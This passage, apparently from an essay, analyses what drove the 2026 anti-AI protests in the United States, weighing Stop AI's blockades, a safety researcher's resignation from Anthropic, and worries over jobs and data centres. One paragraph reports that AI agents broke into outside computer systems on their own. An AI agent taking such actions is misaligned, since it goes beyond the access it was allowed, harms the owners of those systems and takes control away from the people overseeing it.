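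The timing of these events does not support Stop AI's argument. Its last blockade was in February 2025, more than 16 months before hundreds marched in San Francisco. Kaufmyn's trial in June 2026 got almost no coverage, and she went to jail after both the July march and the Washington occupation. Her jailing could have encouraged some of the October protesters, but by then they had heard warnings from people much closer to the companies.

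On September 8 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of "gambling with our lives". The same day Evan Hubinger, who still worked on safety at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade above 10 percent. *The anti-AI uprising is here* (Bright, 2026) links the growing public worry that autumn to the two men's statements. Irreplaceable put both statements near the top of its appeal, followed by warnings from Amodei and Altman. Stop AI had spent two years trying to persuade people that the danger was real, while the October organizers could quote the companies' own staff.

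But the resignation can't explain protests that came before it, and worry did not immediately lead to large protests. Nine days after Coxon's announcement, only about two dozen people came to a rally outside Dreamforce, a large technology conference in San Francisco (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*).

In the same months, the public also learned that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into outside computer systems. These break-ins came closer than any blockade to the kind of trigger Social Change Lab had described, because they made loss of control over AI seem less like science fiction. Their effect is hard to separate from that of the resignations, since each made the other more believable.

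Worries about jobs and data centers better explain the protests as a whole, and both were growing before Coxon resigned. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that concern about AI's environmental impact had increased over the previous year. Protesters also raised these subjects themselves. Gupta feared that her generation would find no work, and protesters in Boston complained about the economy and the environment.

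Irreplaceable's founders also brought experience and allies that Stop AI lacked. Their partners included a national nurses' union, the Women's March and several climate groups, all of which already had members to invite. Extinction Rebellion had similarly drawn on older environmental groups. The drawback of such a broad coalition is that extinction becomes one complaint among many. One of the signs outside OpenAI's office on October 20 read "Water For People, Not Data Centers".
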